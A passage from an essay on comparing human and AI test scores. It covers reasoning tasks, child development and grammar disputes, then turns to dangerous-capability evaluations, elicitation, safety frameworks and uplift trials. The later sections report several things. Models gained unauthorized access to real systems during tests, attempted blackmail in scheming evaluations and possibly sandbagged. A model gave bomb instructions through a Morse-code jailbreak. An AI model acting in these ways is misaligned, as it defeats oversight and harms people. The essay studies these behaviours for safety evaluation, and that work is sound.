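Different students took the two versions, so these figures do not show how many would solve both, but they do set limits. If 25% of a group can solve one version and 75% can solve the other, at most 25% can solve both and at least 75% can solve one or the other. The group's worst-case score is therefore 25% or lower, and its best-case score is 75% or higher.

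*The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) combined 228 experiments. The table gives its results in terms of the E, C, 5 and 4 cards.

| Kind of rule | E only | E and 5 | E, 5 and 4 | E and 4 (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract, such as letters and numbers | 36% | 39% | 5% | 19% |
| Everyday, such as destinations and means of transport | 23% | 37% | 11% | 29% |
| Social, such as a drinking age | 13% | 19% | 4% | 64% |

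These percentages include only people who made one of the four selections, so they overstate success among all participants. In one experiment, 20 of 351 people chose the right pair, which is 6% of all participants but 9% of those who made one of the four selections.

The bar version also changes what participants have to do. They accept the rule and look for people who break it, whereas with letters and numbers they have to find out whether the rule is true. Valiña and Martín ask whether such problems are different versions of the selection task or different tasks. If they are different tasks, success in the bar version shows that people can spot rule-breakers but is weaker evidence that they can test a general claim.

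The standard example of an error in judging probability is a story about Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about social justice as a student. People are asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Yet Stich reports that 89% of people without statistical training ranked it higher, as did 85% of graduate students in decision science. Psychologists call this error the *conjunction fallacy*.

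Asking for counts instead of probabilities can make the error much rarer. In 1988, Klaus Fiedler told participants that 200 people fit Linda's description and asked how many were bank tellers and how many were bank tellers active in the feminist movement. He found that 22% gave a higher number for the feminist bank tellers, while 91% made the error under the original wording.

A medical problem shows a similar improvement. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it has a false positive rate of 5%. What is the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease? Among 1,000 people, about one has the disease and about 50 healthy people test positive, so the answer is about 2%. Only 18% of a group of staff and students at Harvard Medical School came close to this, and 45% said 95%. When Leda Cosmides and John Tooby gave other people the problem with counts instead of percentages,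 76% were right. But their version also stated that the test detects every case and explained that the false positives come from healthy people, so some of the improvement may have come from the clearer text.

### Does the easier wording remove an obstacle or add help?

Fiedler's participants saw both questions about Linda together. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who had devised the Linda problem, argued that this gave them a clue, because seeing the two counts side by side made it easy to notice that one group contains the other. When they had separate groups of students estimate each count, the average was again higher for feminist bank tellers than for bank tellers. Ralph Hertwig replied that the word "and" explained the result. "We invited friends and colleagues" does not mean that every guest was both, so some students may have counted everyone who was either a bank teller or a feminist.

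The two sides then ran experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001), each participant estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a single description. Some groups saw Hertwig's clearer phrase "and are", which should rule out the "either" reading. The table shows the average estimates.

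| Description | With one other question | Alone | With five other questions, after ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

With the clearer phrase, the error disappeared when the question was asked alone but returned when it was asked among others. Kahneman suspected that people analyse the description when they see a single question but judge by resemblance when they see several. The results also depended on the story. In the first experiment, people made no error with any phrase when they read a similar description of a man named James.

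*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, a 2021 replication with 1,032 participants, used both stories. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a database of replications, records a mixed outcome, with the error appearing for Linda but not for James and no support for Hertwig's explanation. So counting does not reliably prevent the error, which does not occur with every story.

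In these later experiments, the error was a difference between the average estimates of separate groups. Nobody gave two contradictory estimates, so the data cannot provide a worst-case score for any one person.

### Cohen's defence of human reason

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that no such experiment could show people to be irrational. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, sets out the argument, which relies on the distinction between competence and performance:

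1. The evidence for any standard of good reasoning is people's intuitions about particular inferences. Philosophers look for the simplest principles that fit most of these intuitions.
2. A psychological theory of people's reasoning competence uses the same intuitions and simplifies them in the same way.
3. The two theories therefore match, and people's competence cannot fall short of the standard. Their errors must come from something else, such as inattention or limited memory.

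Cohen's standard for people is more lenient than best-case scoring, which requires at least one success. He holds that normal people have a rational competence no matter how often they fail.

Stich objects that people may differ in their reasoning competence, as they do in language. Cohen's method would then yield several standards and no way to choose between them. If each person's competence sets their own standard, even a foolish inference is correct for anyone who would accept it on reflection. Letting the majority set the standard is no better, because most people may reason badly about some things. Stich also mentions nineteenth-century logic textbooks that endorse fallacies. One taught that a die face becomes more likely to come up the longer it has failed to appear. Its author had presumably thought about the matter, so inattention is a poor explanation for the error.

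Some people also defend their mistakes on the selection task. Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird showed participants that a card they had not selected proved the rule false. Many agreed that it did, but still insisted that they had not needed to see it. People usually recognise a slip once someone points it out, so this suggests that these participants had not understood what the task required.

*On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1996) defends a more modest view than critics often attribute to the pair. Kahneman and Tversky say they studied errors mainly to learn how judgment works, much as researchers learn about vision from illusions. They deny having claimed that people answer every problem of a given kind wrongly, but they also reject the idea that the errors vanish when people count cases. In one experiment they cite, participants diagnosed 250 patients and learned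 after each one whether the disease was the rare one (25% of cases) or the common one (75%). Participants then estimated how often patients with each symptom had the rare disease, and answered as if the two diseases were equally common.

Their main opponent was Gerd Gigerenzer, who had argued that the mind handles counts better than probabilities. In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, Gigerenzer (1996) denies claiming that counts remove every error, and says that his models predict when judgments of frequency will be right or wrong. By this point neither side held that one extreme described human reasoning. They disagreed about which conditions produce errors and why, questions that experiments can settle.

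Cohen's argument doesn't apply to machines. He holds that people cannot fall short of the standards of reasoning because those standards come from human intuitions, and a language model's outputs are not evidence of what the standards are. His view is therefore a reason to excuse people's errors but not a machine's, though anyone who accepts Stich's objections to it needs a different reason for making that distinction.

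### Easier tests for children

Developmental psychologists face the same choice when they decide at what age an ability appears. Jean Piaget showed children two equal rows of counters, spread one row out, and asked whether the rows still had the same number. Most children under about six said the longer row had more. Piaget concluded that they did not yet understand *conservation*, the principle that rearranging things does not change how many there are.

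In 1974 James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson changed who moved the counters. A "naughty teddy" escaped from its box and disturbed the row, apparently by accident. Among children aged four to six, about 62% said the rows were still equal, compared with about 16% when an adult moved the counters on purpose. McGarrigle and Donaldson reasoned that a child who watches an adult rearrange the row and then hears the question again may think the adult expects a different answer.

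Chris Moore and Douglas Frye tested another explanation in 1986. In some of their trials the teddy changed the number of counters, and in those trials the accident made children's answers worse. The teddy may have distracted them from what happened to the row. A child who always says "the same" passes McGarrigle and Donaldson's test without understanding conservation, so a fair test needs some rows that stay equal and some that don't.

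The false-belief task has a similar history. Three-year-olds usually say that a character will look for an object where it really is, not where the character left it. Michael Siegal and Karen Beattie found in 1991 that more of them answer correctly when asked where the character will look *first*. Without that word, a child may think the question is where the character has to look to find the object. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon tested 15-month-old infants without asking a question. The infants looked longer when an actor reached for the place where she should not have expected the object to be. On the most generous reading, this lowers the age at which children pass the task by more than two years.

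Critics answered that infants might follow a simpler rule, such as expecting people to search where they last saw something, and several later attempts to repeat such findings failed. The evidence is better that older children's difficulty is not just a matter of wording. In 2001 Henry Wellman, David Cross and Julie Watson combined 178 studies and found that some changes to the task raised scores, but preschool children's scores still rose from below chance to above chance with age. If those features of the task had been the whole problem, changing them should have largely removed the effect of age.

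In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell describes infant research in which even the success was disputed. A 2007 study found that infants reached for a puppet that had pushed another up a hill, and not for one that had pushed it down. The researchers concluded that infants prefer helpful characters. In 2012 another group noticed that the climbing puppet had bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the helping scene. When it bounced in both scenes, the preference disappeared. The first group blamed details of the new scenes. In 2024 a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference. Mitchell recommends that researchers keep testing other explanations of a success in this way, and finds that too few do so in work on AI.

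### Matching the conditions

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that when a machine fails where a person succeeds, the machine may lack the ability, or the two may have faced different obstacles. He recommended giving machines some human limits, giving people some machine limits, and adapting the task to each when identical conditions would be unfair.

One of his examples comes from image recognition. A classifier may confidently call a patch of patterned noise a familiar object, which no person would do. But the classifier has to pick a label from a fixed list, while a person is free to call the picture noise. In 2019 Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone showed people such images and asked them which of several labels the machine had picked. People chose the machine's label more often than chance. Part of the original contrast came from the answers each was allowed to give, though the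 result does not show that people see the images as the machine does.

Grzankowski and colleagues make a related complaint about how researchers interpret failures. Psychologists attribute the conjunction fallacy to a shortcut that people use in some situations, not to an inability to judge the probability of two things together. People who study a list with "bed", "tired" and "dream" often report confidently that it included "sleep", and nobody concludes that they have no memory. A systematic failure in a language model could also be limited to some situations.

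People are not always excused, however. Stich quotes three leading researchers on judgment who applied the robustness argument to people in 1976, writing that "people lack the correct programs for many important judgmental tasks".

#### Giving people the altered items

A machine's failure on an altered item shows a difference from people only if people would pass the item. In 2024, Jones, Trott and Bergen pointed out in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory* that Ullman had not tested his altered stories on people. When researchers did test people on altered items, the results varied by task. People did well on problems with scrambled alphabets, which GPT-3 and GPT-4 failed, so the difference between people and machines was real in that case. But people, like the models, did relatively poorly on stories about transparent containers.

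Jones and colleagues gave people and models the same instructions and wording in six tests of theory of mind, but matching the conditions was still difficult. In the false-belief test, 1,156 people each read one passage about an object that someone moves. The researchers then asked where the object was at the start and at the end, and excluded the 513 people who got either question wrong. After smaller exclusions, 613 remained.

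Such exclusions make sense if the aim is to measure what attentive people can do. But when a model loses track of the object, that counts as a failure. Suppose the 613 people answered 83% of the belief questions correctly and the 513 excluded people would have guessed between two locations. Together, the two groups would score 68%. A model that scored 75% would then do worse than the 613 people alone but better than both groups combined.

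The same study shows how to treat people and the model more evenly. In one test, participants said whether a character's remark was literally true and then explained why the character had made it. Jones and colleagues dropped the 7% of trials in which a person got the first question wrong. They gave the model the correct answer to that question before asking for an explanation, so both were judged only on their explanations.

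The number of attempts also has to match. On *Humanity's First Exam*, the leading models' worst-case score of 85.8% required sixteen correct answers in a row, but the human raters' 90.8% came from single attempts. Over sixteen attempts, the human score could range from 21% (0.908^16), if every prompt were equally hard for every rater, to 91%, if each rater always failed the same prompts. We therefore can't tell from the single-attempt figure whether people or models have the higher worst-case score.

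#### Typical and maximum performance

Personnel psychologists distinguish between *typical performance*, how well employees usually work, and *maximum performance*, how well they work when they try their hardest. In 1988 Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli set out three conditions for measuring maximum performance: people know that someone is evaluating them, they accept an instruction to do their best, and the test is short enough for them to keep up the effort. Typical performance is what they do over a longer period when they are not thinking about being evaluated.

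Sackett and his co-authors compared supermarket cashiers' ordinary speed with their maximum speed. The checkout system recorded ordinary speed, and a timed test with a standard set of groceries measured the maximum. The correlation was only about 0.15 for newly hired cashiers and about 0.3 for experienced ones. If speeds follow a normal distribution, the faster of two new cashiers in the timed test would also be faster in ordinary work only about 55% of the time, compared with about 60% for experienced cashiers. A later meta-analysis by Jeremy Beus and Daniel Whitman found a correlation of 0.42 between ordinary and maximum performance across many kinds of work, after correcting for measurement error.

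Evaluations often compare the best performance of either machines or people with the typical performance of the other. A laboratory may spend weeks looking for the prompt and tools that produce a model's best result, then compare that result with the scores of volunteers who earn a dollar for reading a story. The model's score is close to its maximum, while the volunteers' scores may be close to typical. Comparing a model's first answer under an untested prompt with the work of motivated experts favors the people instead. The cashiers' results suggest that neither kind of score can substitute for the other, even in the same person.

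### A dispute about grammar

Some linguists think that unequal standards favour the models. In 2023 Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada asked 80 people and three OpenAI models whether sentences were grammatically correct. People did better, especially at recognising incorrect sentences. The models' answers tended to be yes, and often changed when the question was repeated.

Jennifer Hu and colleagues then compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences in each matched pair, instead of asking the models for judgments. The grammatical sentence nearly always got the higher probability, and Hu and colleagues concluded that the models generalise about grammar much as people do.

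Dentella and her co-authors objected that people had judged single sentences while the models had only had to rank pairs. They looked for the best possible probability cut-off, counting every sentence below it as ungrammatical. With it, two of the models classified 60% and 58% of the sentences correctly, close to the 59% and 56% they had scored when asked directly. For 13 other models, the figures ranged from 55% to 61%. Dentella's team also rejected the idea that asking for a judgment is unfair, since people find such judgments easy.

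The cut-off is a poor test of a model's grammatical knowledge. A long sentence with rare words gets a low probability even if it is grammatical, and matched pairs are designed to cancel out such differences. The critics reply that people can judge a sentence without a comparison, so a model's need for one is itself a difference between models and people. Both points can be true, since the pairs show that the models are sensitive to grammar, while the direct questions show that they could not use this sensitivity to judge single sentences as people do. Calling the models "human-like" because of the first result leaves out the second.

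The two sides also disagreed about how to score stray answers. The models were supposed to reply with C for correct or N for not correct. One wrote an unrelated sentence that happened to end in "C", and Hu and colleagues counted it as a right answer. They removed a reply that contained neither letter. Jones and colleagues had excluded 17 human participants whose answer named neither location, so there is a precedent for removing such replies. Counting the stray "C" as correct is harder to defend. When the critics marked all such replies wrong, people were again more accurate than the two older models, though GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 still did better than people.

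### What can a model show about the human mind?

Cognitive scientists also use language models as evidence about people. Whether a best-case score is good evidence depends on the claim.

#### Can the skill be learned from this kind of data?

Some linguists long held that no system could learn the grammar of a language from text statistics without built-in knowledge of how languages work. A single successful learner would refute this claim. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, argue that language models have come close to learning English grammar this way. The models use the right verb in "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep", although the nearest noun, "bedroom", is singular. They also handle many complex constructions that earlier statistical systems could not.

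Noam Chomsky had taken the opposite view of deep learning in 2019: "Does it tell you anything about human language? Zero." The models' success is some evidence against the claim that grammar cannot be learned from text. It is weaker evidence about children, because a large model trains on far more words than any child hears. To show that a child could learn grammar this way, researchers would need a model that succeeds with the amount and kind of input a child gets.

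A model's failure is much weaker evidence when the question is whether a skill can be learned from language alone. The model may fail because it is too small, has seen too little text or learns in the wrong way, and another model may succeed. Jones and colleagues asked whether exposure to language is enough to learn theory of mind. They mainly tested an older version of GPT-3 that had not been trained on human feedback, because such training would have given it another source of information. It matched people on several tests but made systematic errors on others, especially those that required working out what a speaker meant from what the speaker knew. They conclude that people may need something besides language statistics. Their result is compatible with this, but it does not rule out that a better learner could acquire theory of mind from text alone. The successes of newer commercial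 models do not settle the question either, because their developers train them on much more than predicting text.

#### Does the model work as people do?

The claim that a model works like a person needs different evidence. A system that never makes a mistake on the selection task reasons better than most people, so it is a bad model of them. Two systems could each solve 19% of the abstract problems, as people do in the combined experiments. If one system's wrong answers are usually E alone or E and 5, and the other's are random, only the first resembles people. Their best-case, worst-case and average scores might not reveal the difference.

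Ragni and colleagues used the wrong answers in this way to test theories of human reasoning. Several theories assume that people decide about each card separately. If so, the combinations they choose should be as varied as the separate choices allow. The researchers measured this variety by the entropy

- H = −Σ P_i log₂ P_i

where P_i is the share of people who choose combination i. H is higher when the choices are spread more evenly over more combinations. In the experiment with 351 people, it was 2.8 bits. The researchers simulated the experiment 10,000 times, choosing each card independently at the rate at which people had chosen it. The average was 3.13 bits, and no simulation came out as low as 2.8. People therefore choose cards in combination, and any theory that says otherwise is wrong, even if it predicts the share of correct answers perfectly.

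#### Matching behaviour or matching computation

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* traces much of the disagreement about theory of mind to two meanings of "having" it. A model might give the same answers as people, or it might reach them by the same computation. Hu, Sosa and Ullman illustrate the difference with a robot that raises its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. If the robot has a red dot on its forehead and faces a mirror, it behaves like a child who recognises their own reflection, even though it does not recognise itself.

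They suggest that most favourable studies check whether a model's answers match people's, while most unfavourable ones use altered test items to argue that the model computes its answers differently. If so, both kinds of study can be right about the same model. This explanation fits the dispute between Kosinski and Ullman fairly well, but it fits less well where researchers disagree about the answers themselves, as when a model and people have not read the same stories. Altered items also primarily measure behaviour, so a model's failure on one shows a different computation only if people pass it and researchers have ruled out other explanations.

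Comparing a model's computation with a person's requires some knowledge of how people infer mental states, and psychologists disagree about that. Hu and her co-authors list three proposals. People may reason backwards from an action using a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or read mental states more directly from visible cues. To find out whether a model works the same way as people, researchers need to give both of them tasks on which these proposals predict different mistakes.

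## Which score counts when the question is danger?

Developers and governments run *dangerous-capability evaluations* to find out whether somebody could use a model to cause serious harm, such as through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Whether the model solves problems the way people do doesn't matter for this purpose. Evaluators want the model's best-case score, which safety teams may call the "worst case" because success on these tasks means the model could help someone cause harm.

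Someone misusing a model can reword a request, switch tools and try again, then keep the attempt that worked. The table gives the chance of at least one success when attempts are independent.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 10% | 65% | nearly 100% |

Someone who can try a harmful task 100 times will probably succeed with a model that averages only 1% on it, even though that score looks harmless on a chart of averages. This assumes that failed attempts take little time and carry little risk, and that the misuser can tell which attempt worked. But a failed break-in may alert the defenders, and a failed laboratory experiment may take weeks.

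When an attack has several steps, the chance of success depends heavily on whether the misuser can retry each step or must start over. Suppose there are five steps and a model gets each one right half the time. A single full run succeeds 3% of the time, and at least one of ten full runs succeeds 27% of the time. If the misuser can try each step up to ten times before moving on, the chance of completing the attack is 99.5%. An evaluator who tests only full runs may badly underestimate what a misuser who retries individual steps could do.

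The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first model to complete the attack was a preview that Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. A defender needs to know that the model can carry out the whole attack, even if it usually fails. If its true success rate is 30%, a test with one attempt would miss this ability 70% of the time, and a test with three attempts would miss it 34% of the time.

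### Why a best result is only a lower bound

The best result evaluators have found is a lower bound on what a system can do. Once a model has broken into a test network, later failures do not show that it cannot do so. If it has failed every time, it may lack the ability, or nobody may have found how to bring it out. A claim that a model is safe because it cannot do harm needs an upper bound, a level of performance that nobody misusing the model will exceed.

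Statistics can supply an upper bound for one fixed set-up. If a model fails n independent attempts in a row, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below

- 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

If a model fails ten times in a row, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its success rate is below 26%. After 100 straight failures, that limit drops to 3%. But someone misusing the model with a 3% success rate and 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. To be 95% confident that this person's chance of succeeding at least once is below 10%, the evaluator would have to see more than 2,800 failures in a row.

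Those failures would still be weak evidence about other set-ups. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities discussed by more than 100 participants from 11 countries, mentions a model that gave bomb-building instructions when users asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the model's release. The statement concludes that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". A system may also perform below its true ability during testing, and repeating the same test would not correct for that.

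The lower bound holds only if the successes are real. Riegler and colleagues ran 225 automated attacks on each of two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, to get them to produce harmful content. A language model acting as judge counted 40% of the attacks on Claude as successes. One of the researchers then read those responses and found no usable harmful content in any of them. The judge had often counted well-structured refusals as compliance. For GPT-4o, the same check lowered the success rate only from 61% to 46%.

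The manual check depended on one reader, who kept no record of the individual decisions. But two automated graders using a published rubric also found much less harm from Claude (5% and 12%) than from GPT-4o (43% and 44%). Under best-case scoring, a judge that wrongly accepts 40% of harmless answers would almost certainly accept at least one of ten such answers.

### How far results move with more effort

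Extra elicitation can change results substantially, so the best result found may be well below the true ceiling. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that models got up to 59% further in simulated network attacks when they could use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million, with no levelling off within that range. A larger token budget costs money but requires no special skill, so many misusers could get the same improvement.

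The harness, the software around the model, can matter even more. Riegler and colleagues cite results for a single model on 89 command-line tasks, where its success rate ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on the harness. The tasks tested general computing rather than dangerous abilities, but an evaluator using the weakest harness would have measured only about a quarter of the success rate the model reached with the best one.

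Riegler and colleagues built a pipeline around a very small model, with 1.2 billion parameters, and had it look for nine security flaws they had planted in a program. The full pipeline found all nine. Without the components the researchers had built by hand, the model could not produce a confirmed crash for any of the flaws, though it pointed to the right line of code for two. A defender has to worry about the whole system, but taking away this model would remove little of the danger, because nearly all of the ability came from the rest of the pipeline.

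Developers sometimes know that they have not tried hard enough to draw out a model's full ability. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discusses an Anthropic test of whether a model could time harmful actions strategically. Anthropic considered the model "under-elicited" enough to undermine its confidence in the result. A low score from such a test cannot serve as an upper bound on what the model can do, and Mowshowitz advises assuming that future models will be able to time harmful actions strategically.

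### How evaluators try to close the gap

Evaluators usually start by removing obstacles that someone misusing the model might get around. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes it as standard to run cybersecurity evaluations without the safeguards that released models have. Such tests can be risky. In the four incidents Anthropic assessed, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests because a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

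Evaluators also read the failed attempts. In 2024 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, advised them to separate real failures from "spurious" ones, whose causes a misuser could easily fix, such as a broken tool. This is again a search for auxiliary factors, but here missing an obstacle makes a dangerous model look safe.

#### Matching the effort to an adversary

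Nobody can try every method, so evaluators aim to match the skill, time and money of a realistic adversary. That might mean a commercial chatbot and some persistence for a lone novice, or months of further training by specialists for a state that has stolen the model.

Evaluators have to judge what kind of adversary a model will face in the real world, and they can easily underestimate that adversary's skill. Misusers learn from one another, so a novice can use a method that only an expert could have discovered. Evaluators may therefore need to match the effort of the most skilled person likely to publish a method. A developer that publicly releases a model's weights also has to consider methods that people will invent later, because it can't recall the copies.

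#### Safety margins

A *safety margin* allows for what the evaluators missed. For example, if a model would be dangerous at a score of 60%, a developer that expects others to raise the score by up to 20 points might act once its own best result reaches 40%. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that thresholds need such margins because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. Song and colleagues add that better measurement would reduce the need for large margins. The 60-point spread between harnesses suggests that a margin of 20 points can be too small.

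A margin also requires a score that rises before the model becomes dangerous. If a task is scored only as pass or fail, the score may stay at zero until the first full success, so evaluators get no warning. Counting how many of the 32 steps a model completes in the simulated attack lets them track its progress before then.

#### Deciding when to stop

When a model succeeds at a dangerous task, the evaluators can stop and check that the success is real. When it fails, they have a harder time knowing when to stop. They can be misled if they follow the natural rule of stopping when new prompts no longer improve the best score.

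Suppose an evaluator has tried 20 prompts, further prompts would be drawn from the same pool, and no scores are tied. The chance that at least one of the next 100 prompts beats the best so far is 100/120, or 83%, even though the chance for the very next prompt is only 1 in 21. Many misusers together can easily try another 100. It is therefore safer to set the number of prompts in advance, based on how many the assumed adversary could try, than to stop when the next one seems unlikely to do better. If scores are still rising when that number is reached, it is safer to add a margin.

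### What the rules require

By late 2025, twelve companies had published *frontier safety frameworks*, policies on how they identify and limit catastrophic risks from their models. Some include rules on elicitation. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for tests that approximate the full capability the assumed adversary could extract, using the model's highest settings, the best available harness, and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses for safety reasons. Anthropic's policy from the same period required the company to test models without safety training that could hide their abilities, and to consider what an attacker could gain from fine-tuning and expert prompting.

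Anthropic replaced that policy in 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the new version is built around flexibility and periodic risk reports. He sees it as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies that sign it agree to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that keep the risk of underestimating a model low. They must draw out at least as much capability as realistic misusers could, using tools that match those the model will have in use. The code also requires a safety margin that allows for insufficient elicitation and for later improvements. Signing is voluntary, but it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Riegler and colleagues note that since August 2026 the European Commission has been able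 to request information, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, restrict its availability.

The terms "state of the art" and "realistic" leave much to the developer's judgment, and so does much of the language in the companies' own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues rated the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54%. On risk analysis and evaluation, the median was 17%, and the combined best practices reached only 39%.

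These ratings cover what the companies had written down, which may differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues also accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. But even a well-elicited best-case score cannot trigger action unless someone has decided what score is too high, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

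In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz criticizes Anthropic's biology evaluation of its newest model. He agrees that the model had probably not crossed the company's higher threshold, but asks what result would have shown that it had.

### When safety rests on limited ability

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it is unable to cause harm, because safeguards would prevent harm even if it were capable, or because it is unlikely to attempt harm. Stelling and colleagues describe these as inability, control and alignment arguments. An error in a capability estimate matters most when the control and alignment arguments are weak.

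Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses all three. It considers *misalignment*, the possibility that a model acts against its developers' intentions, and its first main claim is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was most likely low, but based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the safeguards or the alignment training. They found the evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

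When the question is danger, an upper bound on the model's ability matters most. Suppose there is a 5% chance that evaluators have missed a dangerous ability. If independent safeguards would hold 90% of the time, the chance that evaluators missed the ability and the safeguards also fail is 0.5%. If nobody can rely on the safeguards, the chance is 5%. The same upper bound can therefore be good enough for a developer with reliable safeguards but not for one without them.

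Jurkovic and colleagues had limited means of checking the estimate because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

An argument from inability also weakens with each more capable model. Anthropic lists as limitations of its report that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that capabilities could change suddenly with scale. The argument may already have weakened for research automation, where the worry is that AI could speed up its own development faster than people can make it safe. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that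 these models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic meant as an early warning.

METR had criticised the corresponding argument in Anthropic's February report too. It objected in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. An upper bound on full automation would not rule out the danger from that earlier speedup.

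Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### What ordinary users achieve

A best-case score can also overstate danger, because few people use a model as skilfully as a team of evaluators searching for its best result. Researchers measure how much a model helps people in practice by running *uplift studies*, which compare people who have access to the model with people who don't.

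*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is a randomised trial and the largest such study in a biology laboratory. Its 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on five tasks that modelled the production of a virus. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

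The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The differences on individual tasks were not significant either, though the AI group did better on four of the five. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without.

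These models had done very well on written biology tests, sometimes better than experts. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices could not recognise wrong answers or ask the right follow-up questions. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the model, and participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

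So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had assumed that 19% would complete the core tasks without AI and 40% with it. At the completion rate they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The result is evidence against a very large effect on novices in mid-2025, but is compatible with anything from slight harm to a doubling.

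A best-case score over people would be useless here because some novices in each group of the trial succeeded, so the score would be 100% with or without AI. The danger a model adds depends on how many more people succeed because of it. If 1,000 people with harmful aims attempted something that 5% of them could do unaided, a model that doubled that rate would add 50 successes, even though 90% of them would still fail.

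Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", and the models they tested are now more than a year old. Newer evidence is less reassuring. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company has seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials", though he gives no figures there. Anthropic also had teams of specialists work with Claude Mythos 5.2. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But none of the teams' reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

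Critics of *scheming evaluations*, which test whether a model will secretly act against its users or developers, also object to relying on extreme results. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes how Anthropic researchers got models to attempt blackmail in an invented scenario by closing off the other options one by one. The UK AI Security Institute complained in 2025 that many such studies relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. Researchers who run these evaluations reply that extreme examples reveal real dangers. Their examples show that a model can behave this way, but give little indication of how often it would do so in ordinary use.

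In June 2026, in a dispute over a best-case result, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply. It understood the reason to be a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards, that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The government lifted the order on June 30 after testing the safeguards.

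Riegler and colleagues trace the dispute to the lack of a shared way to measure how much the jailbreak added to what people could already do. Anthropic has since proposed rating jailbreaks on a scale from 0 to 4. A jailbreak scores 0 if a publicly available tool, in an equivalent harness and without extra expert help, can produce the same result in a reasonable time.

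## Which score counts when people rely on the system?

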